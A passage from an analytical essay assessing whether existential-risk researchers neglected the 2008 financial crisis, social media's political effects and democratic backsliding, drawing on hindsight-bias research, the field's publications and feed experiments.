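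A field that leaves a subject to specialists still needs some way of hearing from them, just as a family doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist needs to read the cardiologist's letters. Even in 2008, it would have cost very little to have one or two people follow economics and politics for the field and tell the others when the specialists were alarmed. Neglectedness is a good reason to keep such work small, but a poor reason to do none. The number of specialists working on a problem also doesn't show how good they are at it.

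### Hindsight

The other defence, which doesn't depend on the field's ethics, is that financial crises and political upheavals are hard to predict and hindsight bias hides the difficulty. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

He gave students in Israel descriptions of about 150 words of events they were unlikely to know. One was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate without a peace settlement. One group of students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups were misinformed.

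Six versions of the experiment had 24 reported outcomes between them, and in every case students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it had been more likely. In one version, students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent from those who didn't know the result. The average increase over all the cases was 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed far more important to those who believed that the British had won.

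Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They mostly couldn't, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In the final experiment, the closest to what critics of the field are doing, 94 students estimated what *other* students, who hadn't known the outcome, would have said. Those who had read an outcome credited the other students with foresight they didn't have, giving that outcome a higher probability in 14 cases out of 16, by 8.7 points on average.

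The replication record is mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a moderately large effect. The atlas records two lower-profile attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures, but one of these was a statistically non-significant result, which is weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist. The evidence for the bias also extends beyond the Gurkha example. In another study, which Fischhoff describes in the same paper, people predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Some months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

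The remedy that study suggests is to rely on what people wrote before the event and ignore what they remember thinking. This applies to the field's defenders as much as to its critics, since a researcher who recalls worrying in 2019 about Russia may be misremembering.

Hindsight bias is too small an effect to fully defend the field's record. A shift of about ten percentage points would make a one-in-five event feel like a one-in-three event, but it wouldn't explain away a detailed warning published two years early. Fischhoff also allowed that an outcome can teach us something real, as when someone learns about banks by seeing one fail. He thought it unfair to blame people who err in fallible systems "without admitting to that fallibility and doing something to improve the system". The need to improve the system weakens the field's defence, because although nobody could have known the date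 of the next financial crisis, anyone could have known that there would be one and asked what it would do to international cooperation.

### The alarms that nobody remembers

A stronger argument for the defence than hindsight bias concerns how people draw up lists of misses. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his research, Fischhoff credits a book by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. After the attack, people blamed the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise but stood out once people knew which ones to look for.

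A list of misses leaves out the warnings that proved false. Suppose that in 2005 a researcher reads a hundred plausible warnings about politics and economics, five of which will come true. If she dismisses them all, she is right 95 times, but a critic who later lists only the disasters that happened will score her zero out of five. A colleague who takes every warning seriously will score five out of five, after wasting 95 per cent of his effort. The list makes him look like the better judge, although neither of them distinguished the true warnings from the false ones.

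Many warnings of major disruption turned out to be wrong. In the mid-2000s, many serious people expected world oil production to peak and then fall, with terrible effects on industrial society. Around 2012, some economists expected the euro to break up. Existential-risk researchers who ignored both warnings were right to do so, but a list of missed disruptions that starts with the 2008 crisis leaves out those correct judgements. It also leaves out the field's early warnings about engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

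The same omission also makes the field look better than it should, because a list of misses leaves out false alarms. More than two decades later, nobody has built the self-replicating machines that topped Bostrom's 2002 list. He didn't give a date, so he may still be right. But a proper scorecard would have to count the time researchers spent on this danger as well as their neglect of banks. It would also need a rule for selecting cases that doesn't depend on what the field did, such as including every event since 2002 that cost more than a fixed sum. The five cases here were not chosen that way.

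### Where the defences conflict

If the field neglected these subjects on purpose, we would expect its members to have given their reasons at the time and to have treated all crowded subjects alike, political or not. Climate change is a useful test because it is a physical hazard that many researchers already study, and the field ranked it below AI. That fits a policy of avoiding crowded subjects better than it fits a blind spot for politics, although one case can't settle the matter.

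If the events were unpredictable, the field's motives are irrelevant. In that case, specialists and professional forecasters should have been about as surprised as researchers at Oxford. Close attention shouldn't have helped much either, so the field's researchers should have made similar mistakes about AI, which they watched constantly. They should also have exaggerated roughly as many dangers as they neglected.

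Defenders sometimes use both arguments about the same event, but the two are hard to reconcile. One defence is that the field chose not to look, and the other is that looking wouldn't have helped. Anyone who says that economists had the financial system covered is assuming that economists could see trouble coming. If nobody could, the number of economists was no reason for the field to stay away. A defender can consistently cite priorities for the financial crisis and unpredictability for the chatbot, but for any single event has to check what the specialists knew. If they gave clear warnings, the unpredictability defence fails, and the priorities defence works only if the field knew about the warnings and had a reason not to pursue them. If nobody in the field had read the warnings, neither defence applies.

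## The 2008 financial crisis

### How the crisis spread

American house prices peaked in 2006 and then fell in most of the country at once. Banks had packaged millions of risky mortgages into bonds and sold them around the world. The losses on the mortgages alone were small compared with the world economy, but the financial system multiplied them. Large investment banks bought assets mostly with borrowed money. A bank with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own capital becomes insolvent once those assets lose about 3.3 per cent of their value. Much of the borrowing fell due within days or overnight, so nervous lenders could get out by refusing to renew. Banks also held similar assets, so each one that sold in a hurry lowered the value of what the others owned. The models behind the bonds' high credit ratings treated defaults as nearly independent. If four loans each have a 10 per cent chance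 of default, all four will default one time in 10,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if a single cause, such as a national fall in house prices, makes them default together.

World output shrank in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War, and American unemployment doubled to 10 per cent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the United States had lost $6 trillion to $14 trillion of output. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought a disaster that caused $10 trillion in losses would clearly count as a global catastrophe, and that figure falls within the range estimated for the United States alone.

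### What the field had published

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic conceived in 2004, is the natural place to look for the field's views on finance. Few financial topics appear in the headings or index entries for its 22 chapters.

| Chapters | Subject | Financial topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Economic collapse as a candidate catastrophe |
| 2–4, 6 | Astrophysics, evolution, apocalyptic belief, observation selection effects | None |
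| 5 | Cognitive biases | The failure of a hedge fund in 1998 |
| 7 | Systems analysis | Sectors of the economy that depend on each other |
| 8 | Insurance | Enron, the dotcom crash, losses that occur together |
| 9 | Public policy | None; cost-benefit analysis of other disasters |
| 10–12 | Volcanoes, asteroids, radiation from space | None |
| 13–16 | Climate, pandemics, AI, physics experiments | None |
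| 17 | Social collapse | Distrust of banks and money after a disaster |
| 18–22 | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology, totalitarianism | Economic damage from attacks and new technology |

The book's index has entries for gene banks and seed banks but none for financial banks. Under "economic consequences" it lists bioterrorism, nuclear terrorism, advanced nanotechnology and SARS. The book almost always treats economic harm as a result of some other disaster.

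Yudkowsky's chapter discusses Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed so heavily that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by its creditors, alongside "Black Swans", rare and extreme events that people fail to prepare for. The chapter is about bad judgment, so he had no particular reason to ask whether the banking system could fail the same way.

In the chapter on systems analysis, the systems engineer Yacov Haimes warns that two probability distributions can have similar averages and very different tails, and that an average hides rare disasters. If a bank loses $1 billion in each of 99 years and $1 trillion in the hundredth, its average loss is about $11 billion a year, although no year's loss is close to that. Haimes would report the expected loss in the worst range separately. One of the three books he recommends is *The Black Swan* (2007), in which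 the former trader Nassim Taleb warned that banks were growing larger and more alike.

Peter Taylor, a research associate of the Oxford institute who knew the insurance business well, came closest to the subject. He put the world's losses from catastrophes in 2005 at $230 billion, of which insurance covered $83 billion. He also covered correlated losses and copulas, the mathematical functions that describe how separate risks move together. Banks priced mortgage bonds with a simple copula that made joint defaults look too unlikely. But Taylor's chapter was about insurance against physical and legal disasters, and he assumed that money would be available afterwards. He wrote that disasters push up premiums and that "where premiums rise capital follows". He thought insurers' quick response to changing risks might be more effective than regulation. In September 2008, the American insurer AIG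 could not raise enough private capital and needed an $85 billion government loan, largely because it had promised to cover losses on mortgage bonds.

Taylor also spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. In the abstract of his talk, *Insurance and Catastrophes*, he said that computer models had "tamed" the estimation of many extreme risks, and promised to explain why they would fall short on new ones, with biotechnology as his example. He had also started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers and other financial firms, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). So the institute had a contact in finance, but the network's purpose was to advise financial firms, and financial risks don't seem to have become a research topic in Oxford.

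The economist Robin Hanson described something very like a bank run in his chapter on social collapse. He argued that in a severe crisis, people gain more from cheating now and worry less about their reputation later. Once a judge starts taking bribes, thieves grow bolder and others stop investing. People may come to distrust bank accounts or even paper money. Leaders will be tempted to play down the damage, and the public, expecting this, will stop believing them. However, Hanson's examples of what might start a collapse were earthquakes, hurricanes, plagues, wars and revolutions.

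He also had a way to compare disasters of different sizes. For many kinds, the chance of an event more severe than *s* roughly follows a power law,

P(S > s) = k × s^−α.

For deaths in war, Hanson used α = 0.41. Wars ten times as severe are about 0.39 times as frequent, so they do nearly four times as much total harm, and most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. He gave similar figures for floods, forest fires and whooping cough, but none for banking panics, although economists had long historical records of them.

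### A way to doubt small probabilities

A month after Lehman failed, three researchers at the Oxford institute released a paper that applies to the crisis remarkably well, although they didn't write it about finance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The expert's figure is P(X | A), the probability of X given A. But anyone deciding what to do needs the overall probability:

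P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. They imagined a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

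Flaws of this size are common. Ord and colleagues cited one analysis which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Another found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues divided the possible flaws into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. They gave the efficient market hypothesis as an example of a theory but did not develop the example. The hypothesis holds that prices already reflect what is known, and it underlies the Black-Scholes model for pricing options.

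It is easy to carry it further with invented numbers. Suppose a rating model gives a mortgage bond a one in 100,000 chance of heavy losses this year, on the assumption that house prices won't fall across the whole country. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of heavy losses if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002,

or one in 500, about 200 times the model's figure. With only a 0.2 per cent chance of a flaw, the risk would still be about 21 times the model's figure.

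An investor who did this sum in 2006 would have had good reason to distrust top-rated mortgage bonds, but wouldn't have learned what was wrong with the model or when the flaw would matter. The sum also depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. Financial firms knew about model error independently of philosophers, and Taylor had already written about "model risk" in the 2008 book.

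The paper's practical advice might have been more useful. It recommends checking a theory against smaller, more common disasters, having others independently repeat the calculations, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. Regional housing slumps, such as the one in Texas in the 1980s, offered the first kind of check, because defaults had clustered in them.

"Probing the Improbable" used the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as its test case. Critics feared that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong arguments that it wouldn't, and the paper examined how reliable those arguments were. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster through an error in those arguments must stay below about 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the chance of an error were only one in 10,000, the chance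 of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. The paper argued that nobody had justified so low a figure, and called for more analysis.

Physicists sent the first beam around the collider on 10 September 2008, five days before Lehman's bankruptcy. It would be unfair to make much of the coincidence. Ord and colleagues explained that they focused on the collider because the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people and prevent all future generations, so the choice of subject looks deliberate, at least in that paper.

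### Richard Posner's two books

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, is a useful individual case because he wrote about both catastrophic risk and the financial crisis. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. He also wrote the chapter on public policy in the 2008 book. The following year he published *A Failure of Capitalism*, about the crisis.

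Richard Posner could have applied his existing method, "inverse cost-benefit analysis", to finance. It divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, which gives the rough probability implied by the spending. For example, if regulators were spending $1 billion a year to prevent a $10 trillion crisis, the implied probability would be one in 10,000 a year. Anyone who remembered the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management might have thought that too low.

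Posner blamed the crisis mainly on a market failure that regulators had allowed, and he criticised academic economists for being "asleep at the switch". In a September 2009 essay for *The New Republic*, "How I Became a Keynesian", he admitted that until the banks collapsed he had never thought to read John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, the classic work on depressions. He didn't claim to have considered a financial collapse and judged it unlikely.

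Posner's case counts against the idea that the field's ethics explain why it missed the financial crisis. He was not a transhumanist, didn't depend on the field's funders, and measured disasters in ordinary dollars and deaths, yet he chose much the same list of dangers as the field did. Perhaps the word "catastrophe" makes writers think of physical destruction, whatever their moral views. But Posner is only one person, and as a prominent defender of free markets, he may have had his own reasons for not looking hard at banks.

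### What came after

Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), later argued that catastrophes could arrive as unexpectedly as the financial crisis had and do far more damage. The comparison is fair, but it uses the crisis to argue for studying other dangers, such as the misuse of new technology.

The Oxford institute's most direct work on the subject began when the reinsurer Amlin asked whether many insurers' use of the same catastrophe models could create a systemic risk like the one behind the crisis. Insurers use these complicated models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. If a shared model underestimates storm damage, every company that uses it will charge too little and hold too little capital, and all of them will find out after the same storm. Ord and colleagues had written that a second, independent argument reduces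 the danger from a flaw in the first. Insurers that rely on the same model don't have that protection, however many of them there are.

Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 as part of an industry collaboration. Sandberg says it was the first he knew of in the history of Oxford's philosophy department, and that Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016. The researchers studied biases, systemic risk and how beliefs spread through the insurance business, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for the systemic risk of modelling. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". The institute later handed the work over to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

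Little existential-risk research on finance followed the crisis. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 technical reports from 2008 to 2024, and only one title, the Amlin project's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, concerns the financial sector. The institute published most of its research elsewhere, so the list is only a rough guide. Still, nobody in the field seems to have published a dedicated study of whether a financial collapse raises existential risk.

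The closest work may be *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an intern at the institute. Sandberg lists it among the institute's research on the theory of risk. In the paper's model, economic growth can raise the danger at first, but richer societies also spend more on safety, so slower growth might prolong the most dangerous period. This is a reason to think that a long slump could matter, but the model has no banks and doesn't cover how a sudden crisis might affect politics or international cooperation.

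### How much this miss counts

This kind of crisis was foreseeable. Some economists and central bankers had warned about it, and the 1998 rescue of a heavily indebted fund had shown how such a fund could endanger the banks that lent to it. Existential-risk researchers could have seen that weakness without inside knowledge, because two authors in the field had discussed parts of it in 2008.

The financial crisis fell within the field's subject under the 2008 book's definition, but not under Bostrom's 2002 definition. The label "foreseen but discounted" fits the book's treatment, though "named and never examined" would be more exact. None of the contributors who mentioned finance explained why they left the banking system to others.

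The priorities defence is weaker here than it first appears. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, but they did not spend all their time on extinction. A European Union grant paid for some of their early work on human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that researchers sometimes took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books. Academic funding seems to explain its choice of topics at least as well as any calculation about humanity's future. The editors of the 2008 book could also have asked an outside economist for a chapter on banking crises without giving up any research on extinction.

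There is no good evidence that the crisis changed existential risk. It strained governments' budgets and voters' patience, but it also brought the leaders of the largest economies together for emergency talks in November 2008. The field also had reason to study the crisis as a close call. Government guarantees stopped a run on American money-market funds in September 2008, and without such rescues the damage might have been much worse. The Oxford institute took close calls seriously in other areas, and named two of its rooms after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers credited with preventing nuclear war. It doesn't seem to have studied this one the same way.

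Earlier attention from Oxford would almost certainly not have prevented the crisis, and the investment bank Bear Stearns had already needed a rescue by the time the book came out. But the Amlin project suggests that the institute missed a chance to do useful research sooner. It produced a usable answer within about two years of being asked a good question about finance, and it could have asked that question itself five years earlier, because Taylor had described the insurers' commercial models in 2008.

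## Social media's political effects

Facebook opened in 2004, two years after Bostrom's founding paper, and had about 100 million users when *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out in 2008, so it is hard to blame either work for leaving it out. The criticism is that the field neglected social media over the following decade. By 2017 Facebook had two billion users, and many people blamed it, along with Twitter and YouTube, for false news, hatred between political parties and the election results of 2016. Researchers still dispute how much of that blame the platforms deserve, and if they deserve very little, the field was right not to spend time on them.

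### When the field took notice

Sandberg recounts that the Oxford institute started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 and that the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The blog was meant to help people reason better. His history of the institute has headings for extraterrestrial intelligence, digital minds and "deep utopia", but none for social media or politics. He explains that the institute looked for overlooked topics, developed them and moved on once other people had taken them up. That policy gave it little reason to start on social media after 2016, when newspapers wrote about the subject every day. But the policy should have favoured the topic before then, when only some media scholars had raised the alarm.

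Sandberg himself thought the wider problem was important. In *Best problems to work on?*, a blog post probably from 2017, he listed "fixing our collective epistemic systems" (those to do with knowledge and belief) first, before ageing and existential risk. He wrote that a society takes in information, filters it and acts on it, and that networked media let claims circulate and pick up bias just as people were losing faith in the authorities that used to do the filtering. He considered the problem fairly neglected because people worked on small parts of it and not on better systems. But he gave it only one paragraph on a personal site, and it doesn't seem to have started a research programme.

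Effective altruists made a fuller case in May 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Recommender systems, such as Facebook's news feed, pick a few items for a user out of very many. Companies tune them for clicks and time spent, which only loosely match what users care about. People spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1 per cent, the world was losing the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. This estimate hardly involves politics, and Vendrov and Nixon's main argument was that methods for making a feed serve its users might also help to control much more capable AI. They did mention political radicalisation as a side effect, but in October 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak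 and speculative". By then they had joined three other researchers on *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which described cases in which companies had changed real recommender systems to serve human values.

Ord's *The Precipice*, from March 2020, has sections on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, AI and permanent dystopias, but none on social media, which is also missing from his table of risk estimates. Ord did remark that many ordinary social ills might turn out to be risk factors, so his framework could have included social media. The same year, 80,000 Hours published a list of 17 problems that might be as pressing as its top priorities, including recommender systems and the protection of liberal democracy. The entry on recommender systems was two sentences long, and only the second was about information and politics.

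In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, released in September 2020, former Google designer Tristan Harris called social media algorithms an existential threat. Grimes (2020) raised the claim with other effective altruists in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, and suggested that the algorithms might destroy humanity's potential without threatening its survival. A commenter on the post doubted that social media was an existential risk in the movement's sense of the term. The field's first substantial research on the subject came from Cambridge a month later.

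The field took up social media about four years after it had become a front-page political issue. The problem can fairly be labelled "not foreseen" up to 2016 and "taken up late" after that. Even the later attention was slight. 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" in *Preventing the spread of false ideas on social media* and admits that it hasn't looked into it much. Its site's topic index counts 383 items on world problems, including ten on false ideas on social media and 19 on climate change. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field, has no chapter on social media. Rees's preface mentions social media as one of the technologies that helped people cope with the pandemic lockdowns.

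### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a democracy has to act quickly on information that its citizens may not believe. The report was a collaboration between Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It defines an *epistemically secure* society as one that reliably averts threats to how it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information.

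Seger and her co-authors held workshops on invented crises and looked for what went wrong. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* describes four problems. Hostile groups and well-meaning "blunderers" can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. People have more information than attention, so an essential message may not reach them. Closed communities form quickly and reject whatever contradicts them. It has also become harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. Seger and her co-authors warn against fixing these problems one by one, since a remedy for one may worsen another. They recommend mapping the whole system and having a team play the adversary. A year later, Cremer and Kemp called for something similar, a study of vulnerability in place of a list of hazards.

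Social media might raise existential risk in three main ways. The most general is by worsening collective decisions. If voters hold false beliefs that are hard to correct, governments may make bad policy for a long time, including on pandemics and dangerous technology.

Another route is through warnings that people don't believe. COVID-19 provided an example while the Cambridge report was in preparation. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists false cures, stories about the malicious spread of the virus and confusion about face masks, all of which made a united response harder. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues that societies need a certain level of epistemic security to handle the crises they face, and that this threshold is rising. Her argument doesn't depend on public reasoning having got worse.

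A crude calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose that each person with a disease would normally infect two others, and that anyone who believes the official warning cuts the number they infect by three quarters. If 80 per cent of people believe it, each case leads to

2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.8

new cases, and the outbreak dies out. Now suppose that a worse disease would normally spread to three others. With the same level of trust, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak grows. Trust would have to reach about 89 per cent to stop it. Near the threshold, even a small loss of trust could turn a contained outbreak into an epidemic.

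The third route is that social media can make international cooperation harder. Leaders have to defend any treaty on weapons, climate or AI to their own public, which may punish them for compromising if it is angry or misinformed. *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?*, a LessWrong post, calls recommendation systems an "existential risk amplifier" partly because they spread mistrust, hatred and propaganda. This route is the least developed of the three. Most research measures hostility between political parties within one country, and people who detest the other party don't necessarily want a confrontation abroad.

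All three effects could also work in the opposite direction. Social media spreads true warnings as fast as false ones, and it lets people check what their governments tell them. In *Exploring epistemic security*, published in International Security Journal, Seger grants that good information has never been easier to produce and spread, but she worries about whether people can recognise it.

More recent work has largely moved from feeds to AI. Forethought's *Project ideas*, which covers AI's effects on public reasoning, suggests that if people's ways of forming beliefs become bad enough, they may not correct themselves. The damage would then be permanent and so meet Bostrom's definition, but nobody has shown how bad those ways would have to become. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, returns to the Cambridge theme for the British think tank Demos and adds realistic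 fake content to the older problems of distrust in government and the news.

### What the experiments found

All of these routes depend on social media changing what people believe or how they feel about each other. The largest tests of this took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed users less from sources that shared their politics. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts.

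Researchers ran two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) without the platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed.

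| Experiment | Participants | Change | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Chronological feed | Three months | No detectable effect on polarisation or attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook | Roughly a third less content from like-minded sources | Three months | No measurable effect on eight attitudes |
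| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | About 35,000 on Facebook and Instagram | Account deactivated | Six weeks | Little effect on polarisation; Facebook users perhaps slightly less likely to vote for Trump |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | About 1,250 on X | Hostile posts moved up or down | Ten days | Feelings about the other party changed by about two points in 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 4,965 on X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | On: more conservative views on current issues. Off: no effect |

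The Meta results seriously challenge the view that feeds are the main cause of polarisation. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but their attitudes did not change. The deactivation study found a possible effect on votes, though the effect fell short of the significance threshold the team had set in advance. In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reduced people's political polarisation.

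The 2026 paper gives one reason why switching an algorithm off might have no effect even if switching it on did. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Those whom the researchers moved to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all such questions they moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't change.

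The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. Some people who started using the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they later returned to the chronological feed. If the same thing had happened on Facebook before 2020, the Meta teams would have switched the algorithm off too late to see its effect.

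This is plausible, but it rests on only about 1,200 people, who had chosen an unusual setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that such users may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a taste for control. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. X's owner also has strong political views, so other platforms may have different effects. Even here, party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such deep identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

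### Small effects and whole societies

A sceptic can reasonably say that effects of this size don't transform politics. Critics of the platforms reply that such experiments can't detect the effects that matter most. Taking the cars away from a thousand drivers for three months would tell you little about how cars changed cities, because the roads and suburbs would still be there. Similarly, people who leave Facebook for six weeks, like those in the control group, still have friends who use it, read journalists who follow it and vote for politicians who have learned to write for it.

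The other difficulty is that the experiments offer very little evidence on whether effects last. Suppose a platform moves people's attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, too little for even the Meta studies to detect reliably. If every shift lasts, the total after ten years is 0.8 standard deviations, a very large change. If half of the accumulated shift fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.04. The dispute therefore depends less on how big the short-term effects are than on whether they last. The new follows on X suggest that some effects do, at least for as long as people keep following those accounts.

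Other kinds of studies can cover longer periods, but they have more trouble separating cause from coincidence. In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies from around the world. They found that digital media tends to go with more political participation and exposure to news, but also with less trust in institutions, more polarisation and more support for populists. The harms appeared mainly in established democracies, and the benefits more often in new democracies and autocracies. Most of the studies were correlational, though, and people who already distrust their government may spend more time online.

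Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya came closer to showing cause and effect by tracking the spread of fast mobile internet through 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell where the internet arrived uncensored, and populist opposition parties in Europe gained votes. These findings are much closer to the society-wide effect that critics describe. But the study covers mobile internet in general, rather than social media alone, and approval fell partly because people learned about real corruption. In those cases, lower trust reflects a better-informed public, even if it also makes people harder to mobilise in an emergency.

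Long-term evidence also supports the sceptics. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet and social media least. Older voters could still have picked up hostility from cable television, or from politicians who had picked it up online, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that social media feeds make their users partisan. 80,000 Hours called the evidence on false beliefs "mixed", which is still a fair description of the evidence on social media's political effects overall.

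### Whether the field missed something large

By 2016 it was obvious that social media might damage politics. Before that, a researcher could have seen that a few companies were gaining control over what billions of people read, but could hardly have predicted the effects, since specialists with ten more years of data still disagree about them. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covered such damage only if it was permanent. The subject fits easily under Ord's idea of a risk factor, and the Cambridge centre evidently considered it part of its work.

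More attention could have made some difference. Platforms and universities already employed many people to study misinformation, and 80,000 Hours gave this as a reason to work on other things. But very few of those people were asking how a divided public would respond to an engineered pandemic or a nuclear alert. In 2020, it took only six authors and a series of workshops to produce a first answer. The same project in 2016 would have produced results before COVID-19, although governments might well have ignored them.

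There are more signs here than in the case of the banks that researchers set the subject aside deliberately. In a reply to *Donating against short term AI risks*, a forum post from about 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he expected a proper investigation to confirm that reducing AI risk directly was better than improving public reasoning. He also saw "a decent chance" that it would change his mind, which weakens his reason for not investigating. All the reasons on record also date from after the subject had become famous, so they can't explain the silence before 2016.

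Critics could also attribute this neglect to funding. Open Philanthropy, the Oxford institute's biggest donor, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If Cremer and Kemp are right about funders, researchers would be expected to stay silent about social media's political effects. However, there is no public evidence that anyone held back for this reason, and 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy also funded, interviewed Harris at length and asked its listeners to look into the problem themselves.

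The evidence does not settle whether social media changed existential risk. Existential-risk researchers lost little by studying its effects on trust and hostility late if those effects are small or fade quickly. But if the effects build up over years, the field missed a risk factor that bears on nearly every danger it studies and that was growing for most of the field's existence. Even then, researchers would have to show that the lost trust makes catastrophe more likely, which no experiment on social media feeds has tried to measure.

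## Democratic backsliding and populism

Before 2016, existential-risk researchers who wrote about bad government mostly considered a permanent world dictatorship. Democracy instead eroded gradually under elected leaders such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary, who used their office to weaken the courts, the press and the rules of the next election. Many of these leaders were populists, politicians who claim to speak for the real people against a corrupt elite.

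### Caplan's totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote "The totalitarian threat", the last chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, after previewing its argument on his blog at Econlib (2005). He defined totalitarian governments as those that try to remake human nature and so control nearly every part of life. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them didn't last. Hitler's Reich fell within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky, and he thought most of the evidence pointed to luck.

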